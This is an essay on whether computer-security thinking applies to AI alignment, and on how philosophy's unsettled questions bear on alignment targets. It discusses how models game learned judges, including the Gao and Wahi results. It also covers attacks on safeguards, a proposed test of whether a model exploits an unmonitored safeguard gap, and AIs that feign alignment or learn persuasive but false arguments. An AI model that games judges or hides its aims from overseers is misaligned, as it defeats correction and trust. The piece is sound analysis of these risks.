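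Schwinn and colleagues add that tests of language models often mix up two questions: whether developers gave a model the right aims, and whether it keeps to them under attack. For example, some robustness tests penalise a model for reproducing copyrighted text, even if its developers never trained it to avoid doing so. The researchers recommend simpler tests with clear answers. Developers could train a model to keep a key secret unless it receives a particular input, and then check whether attackers can get the key, so no one would have to decide what counts as harm. The researchers acknowledge that a model could do well on such a test and still fail against real attackers.

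Both papers date from February 2025 and discuss whether safeguards on deployed models were improving. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack. They think most of this progress is in average cases, because most models still produced harmful answers under a determined attack.

Some companies had also begun to add separate classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers. Schwinn and colleagues report strong results from these and see an opportunity that image researchers lacked, since a filter can check a written answer for harmful content, but a one-word label like "guacamole" gives it little to check. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers protect users but object that complicated and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. Safeguards could therefore be improving without outsiders knowing by how much.

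After his talk, Carlini conceded that text might be much easier to defend than images. By his rough figures, an attacker can adjust a million numbers in a picture, while a prompt might contain a thousand words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ such prompts, compared with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ allowed changes to the picture, even under the 8/255 limit. But attackers can write anything in a prompt, while the image tests limit them to tiny changes. Carlini worried most that someone could solve the problem for text and he would have no way to confirm it.

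### Worst cases and average cases

Carlini advised alignment researchers not to choose a problem that is a "strict superset" of adversarial examples, meaning one they can't solve without also solving adversarial examples. His 2022 slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, distinguish between robustness to the worst possible attack, robustness to practical attacks and robustness in general. The record of image-classifier defences is mainly about the worst case, so its relevance to alignment depends on how often alignment needs worst-case robustness.

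It needs something close to it when a powerful system searches for whatever a learned judge rates most highly. Suppose the judge rates one bad plan in a million above every good one. If the system proposes a single random plan, the chance of getting one of these is one in a million. If it examines ten million plans and picks the top-rated one, the chance of a bad choice is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10⁷) ≈ 99.995%

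The judge is equally accurate in both cases. The search alone turns a negligible error rate into near-certain failure.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, sorts alignment methods by how exposed they are to this problem. It rates the risk as high when a learned judge supplies the training signal, as in the common practice of training models on a system that predicts human ratings. The risk is lower for training a model to imitate people, and for tools that only inspect a finished model, because neither directly rewards the model for fooling a judge. FAR.AI recommends more work on methods that still function when some of their parts are vulnerable, which is one way to follow Carlini's advice.

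More capable systems are not necessarily more robust. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent that beat a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. They put the chance of solving adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world at 20%, and of never solving it at 35%. They would count it as solved if nobody could exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller failures remained.

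Average-case reliability is often enough when failures are accidental and people can recover from them. Carlini defends the worst-case standard by arguing that if a determined attacker can't make a model fail, it won't fail by chance either. This is a good reason to trust a model that survives attack, but a model that fails under attack may still be very reliable in ordinary use. During the same decade, the best accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images reached 99.5%. If alignment needed only average-case reliability, image classification would be an encouraging precedent.

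Even without an attacker, average-case reliability has to be extremely high if a single failure could be irreversible. A system that makes a million decisions, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, has a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster. Its developers would need a much lower failure rate, but they wouldn't need to make every possible input safe. They would need to come much closer to that if the system, or its training process, were searching for inputs on which their safeguards fail.

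## Whether a model in training behaves like an attacker

Computer security is hard because intelligent people look for the flaws that engineers missed. Alignment has some attackers like this, since users try to trick finished models into misbehaving. But if users were a company's only opponents, it would just have another security problem. The pessimists' argument holds only if there is an opponent inside the system, or if something in the way developers train it works like one.

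### Pope's objection

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that nobody acts as an attacker while developers are giving a model its values. If a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers study it and switch to the other 1%, and it soon blocks almost none. Pope argues that an alignment technique that produces a model with decent values 99% of the time would keep that success rate, because gradient descent, the algorithm that trains the model, follows the same mathematical rules however well the technique worked before.

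Pope considers that very close to a full solution, because developers could train several models and have them check one another. If three models each go wrong 1% of the time, independently, two or more go wrong together in about 0.03% of cases. Checking would not catch a mistake that all the models learned from the same data.

He accepts that clever users can make a chatbot misbehave, but the chatbot doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards its own weak points. He also accepts that a badly misaligned AI would be an intelligent adversary, but it would exist only after alignment had failed, too late to sabotage the research that might have prevented it. Researchers should therefore look for methods that avoid creating hostile systems rather than methods for defeating them.

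Pope also thinks a system can be aligned even if some inputs would corrupt it. Torture or starvation could make almost any decent person act badly, and decent people try to avoid both. He expects it to be far easier to build an AI that avoids inputs that would corrupt it than one that no input can corrupt.

Pope also argues that security intuitions are a poor guide outside security. He says most fields don't need them, which is why people find the security mindset so unnatural. Machine learning seems to him especially unlike security. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a network, or double its size, and it usually still works. By contrast, adding salt to a password after hashing instead of before makes the salt nearly useless, and a rocket with twice the fuel may explode. Pope also imagines a parenting manual that promises provable control over a child's goals, and thinks following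 it would be a terrible way to raise anyone.

The point about swapping layers is weaker than it looks, because it shows that networks tolerate careless changes, while security is about changes that someone has chosen. Image classifiers also tolerate random noise, but an attacker who chooses the noise can make them mistake a cat for guacamole.

The parenting example is better. A commenter under Pope's post answered that parents do childproof their homes, but childproofing protects a toddler from the stairs and has little to do with the toddler's values. Parents do have two advantages over AI developers, because their children have brains much like their own and nobody scores a child millions of times against a fixed checklist. A child who was paid each time the floor looked tidy would soon learn to hide the mess under the bed.

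### Strong optimisation without malice

The pessimists' reply starts from cases like the tidy-looking floor. In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky agrees with Pope that a properly aligned AI is not an adversary, and the last rule there is never to end up facing a superhuman adversary. But Yudkowsky thinks developers need something like a security engineer's suspicion to achieve that alignment. Anyone who gives a system a measure to maximise implicitly claims that no unwanted outcome scores higher than the wanted one, and a powerful search tests that claim.

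One of Yudkowsky's examples comes from the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thought that an AI would do science and make art if its goal was to get better at compressing what it senses. Yudkowsky pointed out that the AI could score much higher, without any ill will towards Schmidhuber, by building a device that encrypts an endless string of zeros and later reveals the key. The data would look random until the key arrived, and would then compress to almost nothing.

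FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* applies the same idea to training, where it says the adversary "might be a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent).

### Why the highest score is usually too high

A small example shows how errors build up without anyone wanting them. Suppose a developer has n plans to choose from. Each has a true value V, and the developer sees only a score

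U = V + E

where E is a measurement error. True values and errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores are therefore fair, in the sense that a plan's error is as likely to be negative as positive. The developer picks the plan with the highest score.

| Plans compared | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Winner's error | True value if errors are heavy-tailed |
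|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | about 0 |

These are averages over many repetitions. With normal errors, the winning plan's error triples as the number of plans grows from ten to a million, because a plan needs luck as well as merit to beat 999,999 others. Its true value also triples, so the developer is right to pick it but would be wrong to take its score as its true value. *Goodhart's Curse*, an essay that states the pessimists' argument in general form, acknowledges this case and also that nobody has yet written down convincingly when the argument applies.

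In the last column, the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which is heavy-tailed: half of the errors lie between −1 and 1, but a few are enormous. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten plans still helps, but the highest-scoring of a thousand is hardly better than a random plan, because it is almost always the one with the biggest error in its score. Thomas (2023) concludes in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that, when errors are independent of true value, developers can optimise as hard as they like if the errors are light-tailed but should hold back if they are heavy-tailed.

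Picking the option with the highest estimated value can be worse than picking at random when the options people understand least are also the bad ones. *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example of five actions worth $10 each, with estimates typically off by $2, and five that lose $20 each, with estimates typically off by $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will pick a losing one about 90% of the time.

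Large real differences between options give some protection. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, the decision analysts Smith and Winkler (2007) consider a choice among three options whose estimates have normally distributed errors. If all three are equally good, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If their true values are three standard deviations apart, the average shortfall is 0.07 standard deviations and the chooser finds the best option 98% of the time.

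### What happens in training

The arithmetic can't show which of these cases training resembles, so we need experiments. In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues trained models against a learned judge while a fixed "gold" model stood in for human raters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of how far the model's outputs had moved from where they started, then fell with heavier training. The gap between the judge's score and the gold score grew predictably, as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes, so developers have some chance of stopping in time.

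*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a model that can give three answers, of quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The model gives the worst answer only 2% of the time and splits the rest equally, so its average quality is about 0.74. The judge usually scores better answers higher, but it scores the worst one highest. Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the judge's score and a smaller λ means harder training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. As λ shrinks, the worst answer's probability approaches 1 and average quality falls towards 0.4. Anyone who checked the judge on the model's ordinary output before training would have found it useful.

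Developers can run into the same problem without changing a model's parameters. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system that repeatedly revised a model's written instructions to get higher scores from an automated judge. One revision raised the pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the model got no more precise at its job of identifying defects. Wahi stresses that flawed judges don't always do harm, because a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

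Wahi also describes a cycle that weakens Pope's contrast with security. Developers notice that a model has exploited their judge, repair the judge and train again, and the new training favours whatever errors remain. Pope is right that gradient descent doesn't adapt to a technique that developers use once, but companies train repeatedly and mostly repair the failures they can see. Even with no one deliberately attacking it, a judge that was 99% reliable before another round of training may be much less reliable afterwards, as happens to security products.

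### From a flawed score to a hostile system

None of this produces an AI that is trying to beat its developers. A commenter on *AI safety mindset* separates two worries that the essay conflates, roughly outer and inner alignment. The first is that the measure X may be a bad one, and the second is that optimising for X may produce a system that pursues a different goal, Y. The commenter finds the worry about bad measures easy to defend and the worry about different goals much more speculative, and says the essay never argues for the latter.

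Yudkowsky replied with the pessimists' usual example of evolution, and added that an advanced system pursuing Y might deliberately pretend to pursue X. Such a system would be an attacker in the full sense. The selection example does not support this possibility, because a plan selected for its lucky score has no aims of its own.

Pope rejects the comparison with evolution. He argues that evolution shaped the genes that set up human learning, but each person learns to like ice cream by eating it and enjoying it. So, in his view, people were not trained in one environment and then released into another where they suddenly behaved differently. His advice to developers is simply not to reward AIs for bad actions. A commenter asked whether this amounted to telling developers to use the true reward function. The objection is fair, because developers lack an error-free way to judge what AIs do.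 But it returns the argument to flawed measures and does not strengthen the case for expecting a system with hidden goals.

### Demanding a working exploit

People with security experience also disagree about what their field teaches. *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* takes its title from a rude hacker slogan meaning that critics should produce a proof of concept, a working demonstration of the flaw, or get out. Newcomers to security often think of attacks that almost work but fail on small details, frequently because a competent defender had already thought of them.

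The post imagines a partygoer in the 1980s who warns a programmer that software written in C lets outsiders overwrite memory. They guess how an attack would work and agree to make the program's own code read-only, which wouldn't stop the real attack. In a second version, the programmer insists on a demonstration. The partygoer spends eight weeks building one and discovers that the original idea was wrong, because an attacker can send instructions disguised as data and make the computer jump to them. The pair then forbid the computer to run anything stored in the memory that holds the data, which blocks the attack they have seen. A cleverer attack still gets through later, so the post recommends demonstrations as a way to avoid solving imaginary problems but doesn't promise that they will make a system safe.

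Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar demand of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expected a book with that title to offer evidence, but found that Yudkowsky and Soares give vague theoretical arguments illustrated with long parables. Their complaint is stronger against the claim that training will produce a system with hostile aims than against the claim that optimisation exploits flawed judges, which Gao's experiments and Wahi's case demonstrate.

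A pessimist can answer that waiting for the decisive demonstration would be fatal. A later reviewer of the *POC || GTFO* post remarked that nobody should want a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence, and suggested a milder rule, that people should demonstrate the problem or admit they are unsure. That seems about right, and security researchers don't always wait for a demonstration. In 2006, cryptographers held a conference on codes that could resist quantum computers, when the best demonstration of the threat was a quantum computer that had factored 15. But they had a mathematical argument that a large enough quantum computer would break existing codes, which is more exact than any argument alignment pessimists have.

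Small demonstrations are also harder to interpret in alignment than in computer security, where someone who claims to have broken into a computer can usually prove it by showing what was on it. Pope gives the example of "optimization demons", self-sustaining patterns that exploit flaws in a training process. One researcher built an artificial setting in which gradient descent produced such a pattern. Another enlarged the setting from 16 dimensions to 1,000, which made it slightly more like a real network, and got very different results. These results weakly suggested that larger networks are less prone to the problem, but people disagreed about what either experiment meant.

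### Which version of the analogy survives

The version about optimisation pressure holds, within limits. Developers who train a model on a learned judge should expect training to find the judge's rare errors, and to find more of them the harder they train. Unlike an attacker, gradient descent doesn't hold flaws back for later or target safeguards that don't affect the score. It favours concealment only where concealment scores well. The judge's errors are a reason to stop training early and keep some tests out of it, but only a weak reason to expect failure, because the damage depends on how large the rare errors are.

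The version of the argument about an already misaligned system describes a much more dangerous opponent. It explains why a failure of alignment would be so hard to correct, but it can't show that alignment will fail, because it assumes that it already has. Pope and Yudkowsky agree that developers must avoid creating this opponent, but they disagree about how likely ordinary training is to create it. The history of computer security provides little evidence about that likelihood.

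An experiment could help distinguish the effects of optimisation pressure from hostile aims. Developers could leave a gap in a safeguard that has never affected the model's training score, and vary whether the model has reason to think anyone is watching. If optimisation pressure alone explains the model's behaviour, it should misuse the gap only where the gap resembles something that training rewarded, and being watched should change its behaviour only if being watched affected its score in training. A model with hostile aims of its own would use the gap mainly when it expected nobody to notice, even if nothing similar had earned it a reward.

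Neither version would apply if true quality kept rising with the score however hard developers trained, and repairs to the judge held up through later rounds. Gao's results already count against the first condition for at least some learned judges. If a model left the planted gap alone, the result would be harder to interpret, because a hostile system that recognised the test would do the same.

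## Surveys and arguments: philosophical questions that stay open

Philosophers can't measure their progress toward an answer, as fusion researchers can by taking measurements of a plasma, or count their mistakes, as people testing an image classifier can. They have argued about free will and the basis of morality for more than two thousand years and still disagree about both. Some people who worry about AI think this record matters because a powerful AI will have to act on answers to such questions, whether or not anyone has settled them.

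### Dai's five routes

The computer scientist Wei Dai had been making this case for years, by his own account without much success, when he posted it as *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* in 2019. Its premise is that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. Dai could at first think of three ways for that to happen, and other people later suggested two more:

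1. People solve the important problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, which means understanding philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into the AI.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or consults simulations of them.
4. Everyone agrees to halt technology after AI arrives but before anyone colonises space. People then spend thousands or millions of years on the questions, perhaps with help from AIs.
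5. AIs remain obedient to their users. Enough users care about philosophy, and their AIs protect them and their share of resources until someone finds the answers. Ignorance causes no disaster in the meantime.

The first two routes require philosophers to do before a deadline what they haven't done in two millennia. The third risks copying whatever is wrong with human reasoning, and the fourth needs cooperation on a scale that no government has achieved. The fifth leaves users open to manipulation while companies compete to give them whatever they ask for. Dai concludes that something is likely to go wrong on any of these routes, so the range of outcomes that count as success is narrower than developers may think.

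A commenter called this an argument from lack of imagination. Dai answered that finding only difficult routes after a long search is some evidence that the problem is hard. The commenter, who works in physics, accepted this but offered a contrary example from quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons. The theory seemed to break down at extremely high energies, and Soviet physicists rejected the approach for years. Others found ways to make calculations despite the problem, and the theory became the most precise in physics, although by the commenter's account it is still mathematically inconsistent. Alignment methods could likewise work well even if the philosophy behind them is unfinished.

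Dai accepts that people might get lucky and need only a little philosophy for a fairly good future, but he thinks it fairly likely that they will need at least a hundred years. He is more pessimistic on this point than Yudkowsky, who believes that a century with unlimited retries would be enough to build an aligned superintelligence.

Dai later added that alignment researchers should understand what values are in order to give a machine good ones. This is the subject of metaethics, which asks whether moral claims can be true and what would make them so. Every theory in metaethics faces serious objections, so a competent alignment researcher, human or AI, ought to be unsure which is right. But an AI that is unsure about this can't be certain that it should serve human intentions. If there are objective moral truths, for example, perhaps it should follow them when they conflict with what people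 want. Dai worries that training for alignment would teach a model to suppress or hide such doubts.

One reply is that developers could divide the work among several systems. One could study philosophy without acting on its conclusions, while others act on people's behalf or simply follow instructions. This seems a good answer if developers can keep the jobs separate, but it's less reassuring for a single general system that does all of them.

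### What philosophers believe

In November 2009 David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers at 99 leading departments, mostly in English-speaking countries, about 30 well-known questions. About 47%, or 931 people, responded. PhilPapers, the online philosophy index that ran the survey, counted 3,226 respondents in total, including students and others.

Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020 with 100 questions and a broader group of 7,685 philosophers who publish in English or teach in English-speaking countries. Of these, 1,785 (23%) completed it. The table gives the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each main answer. Respondents could choose more than one, and many gave some other answer.

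| Question | Main answers in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Yes 80%, only minds and ideas exist 7%, we can't know 5% |
| Is there a god? | No 67%, yes 19% |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, even if physics determines our actions 59%; yes, because it doesn't 19%; no 11% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes 52%, no 32% |
| Are there objective moral truths? | Yes 62%, no 26% |
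| What is the basis of right action? | Virtue 37%, duty 32%, consequences 31% |
| What makes a life go well? | A list of objective goods 53%, getting what one wants 19%, pleasant experience 13% |
| Which political theory is best? | Egalitarianism 44%, communitarianism 27%, libertarianism 13% |

The 2009 results were similar. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers (2014) counts only one view with more than 80% support, that there is an external world we can know about. On 23 of the 30 questions, the most popular view had less than 60% support.

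Bourget and Chalmers used the second survey to measure how much philosophers' views had changed after eleven more years of work. For each answer, they calculated a "swing", the change in its lead over the average support for the answers to that question. If 50% of philosophers choose one of two answers and 30% choose the other, the average is 40% and the first answer leads it by 10 points. Among philosophers who answered both surveys, most swings were under 2 points. The largest was 5.9 points, towards the view that one shouldn't divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one.

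Support grew for some majority views, such as the compatibility of free will with determinism, but also for some minority views, so not all the movement was towards agreement. A view with 60% support that gained a steady two points every eleven years would take 165 years to reach 90%.

These surveys probably make philosophy look more divided than it is. Most people who received the second one didn't complete it. Bourget and Chalmers also chose questions that philosophers would recognise, and many of those are well known because philosophers still argue about them. A survey of chemists that covered only open questions in chemistry would also find plenty of disagreement. Chalmers therefore suggests looking at what became of the big questions of the past. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert listed 23 important unsolved problems. By Chalmers's count in 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved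 about ten and partly solved seven. Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* appeared in 1912, and philosophers haven't reached universal agreement on any of its problems.

### Why the arguments don't settle anything

Chalmers argues that there has been no "large collective convergence to the truth" on the big questions of philosophy, though he doesn't deny that the field makes progress. By "large" he means as much convergence as in mathematics and the natural sciences, and he uses "collective" to exclude cases in which a few people found the truth but failed to persuade the rest. He guesses that if the views that gained ground are true, perhaps 10–20% more philosophers in 2009 than in 1809 held true beliefs about the big questions of 1809.

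He traces the difference to the premises of philosophical arguments. Mathematicians start from axioms and physicists from repeated measurements, and anyone who denies these loses credibility. Philosophers rarely have premises that are as secure as these and also strong enough to settle a big question.

In a familiar argument, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. If only consequences matter, the surgeon should do it. Critics say that would be wrong, so more than consequences must matter. Defenders can reply that it wouldn't be wrong, or that doctors who kill patients have bad effects in the long run. Either reply preserves the theory in a more careful form, and critics then look for a new case. Chalmers calls the usual result of such exchanges "sophisticated disagreement".

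Philosophers do better at refuting specific claims. The standard example is Edmund Gettier's argument that knowledge isn't just justified true belief. Someone who reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier has a good reason for a true belief, but is right only by luck. Chalmers lists this among the questions on which philosophers have largely converged. But in 2020, 24% of those who answered the question still accepted or leaned towards the old definition. If this is one of philosophy's clearest results, philosophers call a question settled with much less agreement than mathematicians do.

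Without an agreed test for a correct answer, each generation of philosophers has less to build on. A mathematician can use a colleague's theorem without proving it again. A philosopher who relies on a colleague's conclusion loses every reader who rejects it. Suppose a plan for a good future depends on the answers to five philosophical questions, that 60% of philosophers accept the plan's answer to each, and that their views on the five are independent. The share who accept the whole plan is

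0.6⁵ ≈ 8%

In reality, philosophers' views tend to be correlated, so more of them would accept it. But a long chain of reasoning loses support at every step unless people can check the steps.

*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) describes how professional philosophers have published more and more over the long term without converging on the field's big questions. According to LSE's summary of the paper, philosophers are sceptical about relying on each other's published findings, and most publications seem to increase disagreement. Yudkowsky fears the same would happen in alignment if the field received a billion dollars.

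It isn't clear why philosophy is like this. Chalmers considers seven explanations and thinks each may be partly right. The most popular is that a question stops counting as philosophy once someone finds a reliable way to answer it, which is how physics, psychology and linguistics became separate fields. If so, philosophy's record is partly a result of how people use the word "philosophy", since the solved problems count as successes for other fields. Chalmers objects that the new fields often left the original questions open. Psychologists, for example, haven't explained how mind and body are related.

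This explanation gives some reason for hope about alignment. Researchers have already turned parts of the subject into experiments, such as training a model on a flawed judge's verdicts and measuring the damage. Those parts may develop as physics did, even if the rest of the subject doesn't.

### No progress, or new questions

*There Is No Progress in Philosophy* (Dietrich, 2011) makes a much stronger claim than Chalmers does. Dietrich imagines Aristotle visiting a modern university, where a physics lecture astonishes him and he faints in a biology class. But in a philosophy class, he recognises the subject and starts correcting the professor.

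Dietrich concedes that scientists rarely persuade their opponents either. But better scientific theories win over the next generation, whereas he thinks no philosophical theory ever does. The surveys give this some support, because younger philosophers replaced some of their elders between 2009 and 2020, yet no view gained or lost more than 7.5 points at comparable departments. But eleven years is a short time even for scientists to change their minds.

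Only 4% of philosophers surveyed in 2020 thought there had been no philosophical progress, while 47% thought there had been a little and 42% a lot. Dietrich's reply is that philosophers suffer from anosognosia, a condition in which patients deny an obvious disability. He could give the same diagnosis whatever philosophers told him, so it adds no evidence for his view.

In *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, Stoljar argues that philosophy does make progress. He calls himself a reasonable optimist because he thinks philosophers have solved reasonably many problems and should expect to solve reasonably many more. He thinks people overlook the solutions because a similar problem usually replaces the solved one.

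Descartes argued that the mind can't be physical. He took matter to be nothing more than extension in space, which geometry had made perfectly clear, and he was sure that thought was something else. His argument failed after scientists and philosophers decided that matter fills space rather than being space, because nobody could then claim, as he had, to understand matter completely. Philosophers still argue about consciousness and matter, but Stoljar says they are asking a different question about the same topic.

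Stoljar treats David Hume's problem of induction in the same way. Hume asked what justifies inferring from past observations that, say, all emeralds are green. Stoljar reads Hume as assuming that an inference is reasonable only if the evidence logically guarantees the conclusion. Few philosophers now accept that assumption, since evidence can make a conclusion probable without guaranteeing it.

In both cases philosophers faced three claims that couldn't all be true and solved the problem by giving one up. Critics call this merely negative progress. Stoljar replies that nobody can resolve a contradiction without rejecting something, and that historians and scientists also face new questions after they answer old ones. Slezak (2018), in *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, objects that Stoljar neglects the historical evidence, and that some disputes about the mind have essentially not changed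 since the seventeenth century.

Stoljar seems right that Dietrich exaggerates. But the kind of progress Stoljar describes is of limited use to someone with a deadline. If an AI has to decide whether a computer program can suffer, its developers need an answer to today's version of the question, and the fact that Descartes's version is settled won't help them much.

### Two things people mean by alignment

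Most technical researchers call an AI aligned if it does what its developers or users intend. Others use the word for an AI that brings about what is actually good, a far more ambitious goal. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, a forum essay, lists five possible targets: individual users, shareholders, a democratic majority, the developers themselves, and objective morality or what humanity would want after ideal reflection. A commenter replied that only the last would be worth achieving, because the other four would leave the world full of competing AIs that are hostile to each other.

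Philosophy's record is relevant mainly to that last target. Suppose someone asks an AI to book the cheapest train that arrives before noon. If the train arrives at two o'clock, the customer can see that the AI has failed, and neither needs a theory of value. Checking gets much harder when the AI is more capable than the person, or when it has learned in training to exploit a judge's errors. But the difficulty then is mainly in finding out what the system is doing, and agreement among philosophers wouldn't remove it.

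The best-known alignment pessimists mostly worry about failures that don't depend on unresolved moral questions. MIRI is more concerned with inner alignment than with the choice of goal, and people can judge whether an AI meets Yudkowsky's standard of probably not killing more than a billion people without settling the disputes between moral theories. Philosophy's failure to converge therefore does little to support the pessimists' main argument, except as an example of how a field can fail to recognise its own progress.

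An AI meant to bring about what is good would immediately face philosophical problems. It would have to decide whose interests count. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey, 48% of philosophers thought it permissible to eat both animals and animal products, 27% would allow only the products, and 18% would allow neither. In the same survey, 39% accepted that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27% rejected this. The AI would also have to compare futures with different numbers of people in them. Philosophers have proved that every possible theory of how to do this has some consequence that is hard to accept.

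A philosopher who moved into AI safety cites Derek Parfit as an example of how little a large effort may achieve on such questions. Parfit spent decades on *On What Matters*, trying to settle ethics and metaethics, and tried hard to get other philosophers to agree with him, but few did. Some didn't share his most basic intuitions, and he had no further argument to offer them.

Dai compares AI companies, whose alignment teams have almost no oversight from professional philosophers, to a fusion reactor project with engineers but no physicists. The same philosopher replied that at least a few philosophers work on alignment at Anthropic. Dai acknowledges that the comparison is too generous to philosophy, because philosophers, unlike physicists, mostly have no settled theories to pass on.

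The two targets aren't completely separate, since an AI can change what people intend. Suppose a user asks for help deciding whether to leave their children a fortune or give it to charity. The AI could order the considerations to make either choice seem obvious, and the user would then sincerely intend whichever one it had favoured. To build an AI that serves the user's intentions, developers need some view of which ways of changing someone's mind are legitimate. People already recognise many clear cases of manipulation, so developers don't need a complete theory, but the harder cases raise philosophical questions.

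### Fair rules instead of true ones

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, suggests that people who disagree about morality can look for fair principles to live under together, and that these can serve as a target for AI in place of the true moral theory nobody has found. *Justice After Identity* (2026) takes a similar approach, treating people's preferences as evidence about what an AI should do but not as the final standard. People then need a procedure for weighing preferences and settling conflicts.

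No procedure for combining people's preferences is perfect. Suppose three people rank three policies. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever policy wins, a majority would rather have another. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining rankings of three or more options can meet several reasonable-sounding conditions at once. Democracies have always had this problem and still pass laws.

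Lawyers have long worked together without agreeing on first principles. A legislature can ban "unreasonable" noise even if its members have no shared theory of reasonableness, and judges then decide case by case what the word means. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, proposes that AI developers do something similar, using AI to generate cases that specify what general rules mean. People could then agree on what a rule requires in practice while still disagreeing about values.

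People who disagree about moral theory can often agree about what to do. Dietrich points out that everyone in his department knows slavery is wrong, although no two philosophers would explain why in the same way. In the 2020 survey, philosophers split three ways on what makes an action right, but 82% thought early abortion permissible and 75% thought capital punishment wrong. That agreement may partly reflect their politics, since they preferred socialism to capitalism by 53% to 30%. They also split over some practical cases, such as eating meat.

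Fairness is also contested, for example between egalitarians and libertarians, so Gabriel's proposal doesn't avoid philosophy entirely. Its advantage is that it is much easier to check whether most people will accept a procedure's result than whether that result is morally true. This works only while their acceptance is genuine. *Justice After Identity* warns of "alignment-induced consensus", and an AI that was good at persuasion could produce wide agreement with almost any rule.

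### Leaving philosophy for later

Paul Christiano thinks researchers should treat controlling AI and answering philosophical questions as separate problems, because people who can control an AI can keep thinking about philosophy after they have built it. He therefore rejects an earlier argument that the builders of a powerful AI would have to settle its answers to philosophical questions at the start. He acknowledges that some mistakes will be harmful in the meantime, for example in deciding how much risk of extinction to accept for the sake of speed. He guesses that the total harm will be modest over the next "subjective century", but he is much more confident that the two problems are separate.

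Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, took a similar view in an exchange with Dai under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. He was most optimistic about the fifth route, in which AIs stay obedient and people who care about philosophy eventually find the answers. He argued that if those people worry that an AI might corrupt their values, they can tell it so, and an obedient AI will take care. Dai objected that in a fast-moving world the AI would have to ask its users about many things, and the questions might corrupt the users' values. Shah answered that the AI could hold back the risky questions until it had helped people work out which ones were dangerous.

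Dai doubted that AI could help much with that, because working out how to do philosophy well is itself a philosophical problem. He also expected customers to pay more for technical ability than for philosophical ability, so companies would spend more on developing it and technology would get further ahead of philosophy. Shah thought the relevant comparison was with a world without AI, where technology is already ahead. He suspected that AI might even narrow the gap, because humans are barely capable of philosophy and have more room to improve at it, though he called this intuition fragile and probably wrong.

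Whether AI can help depends partly on how much philosophy resembles other research. *Philosophical Methodology* (Stoljar 2025), a book review, discusses anti-exceptionalism, roughly the view that philosophers gain knowledge in much the way other researchers do. If this view is right, AI systems that do original work in mathematics may soon do good philosophy as well. A sceptic can reply that mistakes in other subjects come to light and get corrected much more quickly. An AI could act on a false moral theory for centuries without any experiment going wrong, whereas it would soon run into trouble if it believed that 2 + 2 = 5.

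The philosopher who described Parfit's difficulties is still fairly hopeful about AI assistants. He imagines one that sets out every view on a question, the serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Philosophers spend whole careers working out small parts of this, and their successors can't be sure that even those parts are correct. Such an assistant could speed up philosophy without having any views of its own.

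Dai answers that the map would grow too fast for anyone to read. If each argument attracts three replies, the tenth round alone contains

3¹⁰ = 59,049 arguments

Someone has to decide which branches of an argument are worth following, and philosophers who have read the same literature often judge it differently. Busy people would be tempted to let the AI draw the conclusions, but its answers might be hard to check. In chess, for example, confirming that a move is the best can take as much work as finding it.

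This is why Dai worries about persuasive bad arguments. If companies train AIs on human approval, the AIs may learn to produce philosophy that people find convincing, whether or not it is true. If a convincing bridge design is mistaken, engineers can see the bridge fall down, but a mistaken argument about the value of future generations may have no such visible result. One commenter replied that the problem is general, since in any subject, including economic policy, training on human approval can reward work that only looks good. Dai thinks philosophical errors are more dangerous because people can probably recover from a bad economic policy.

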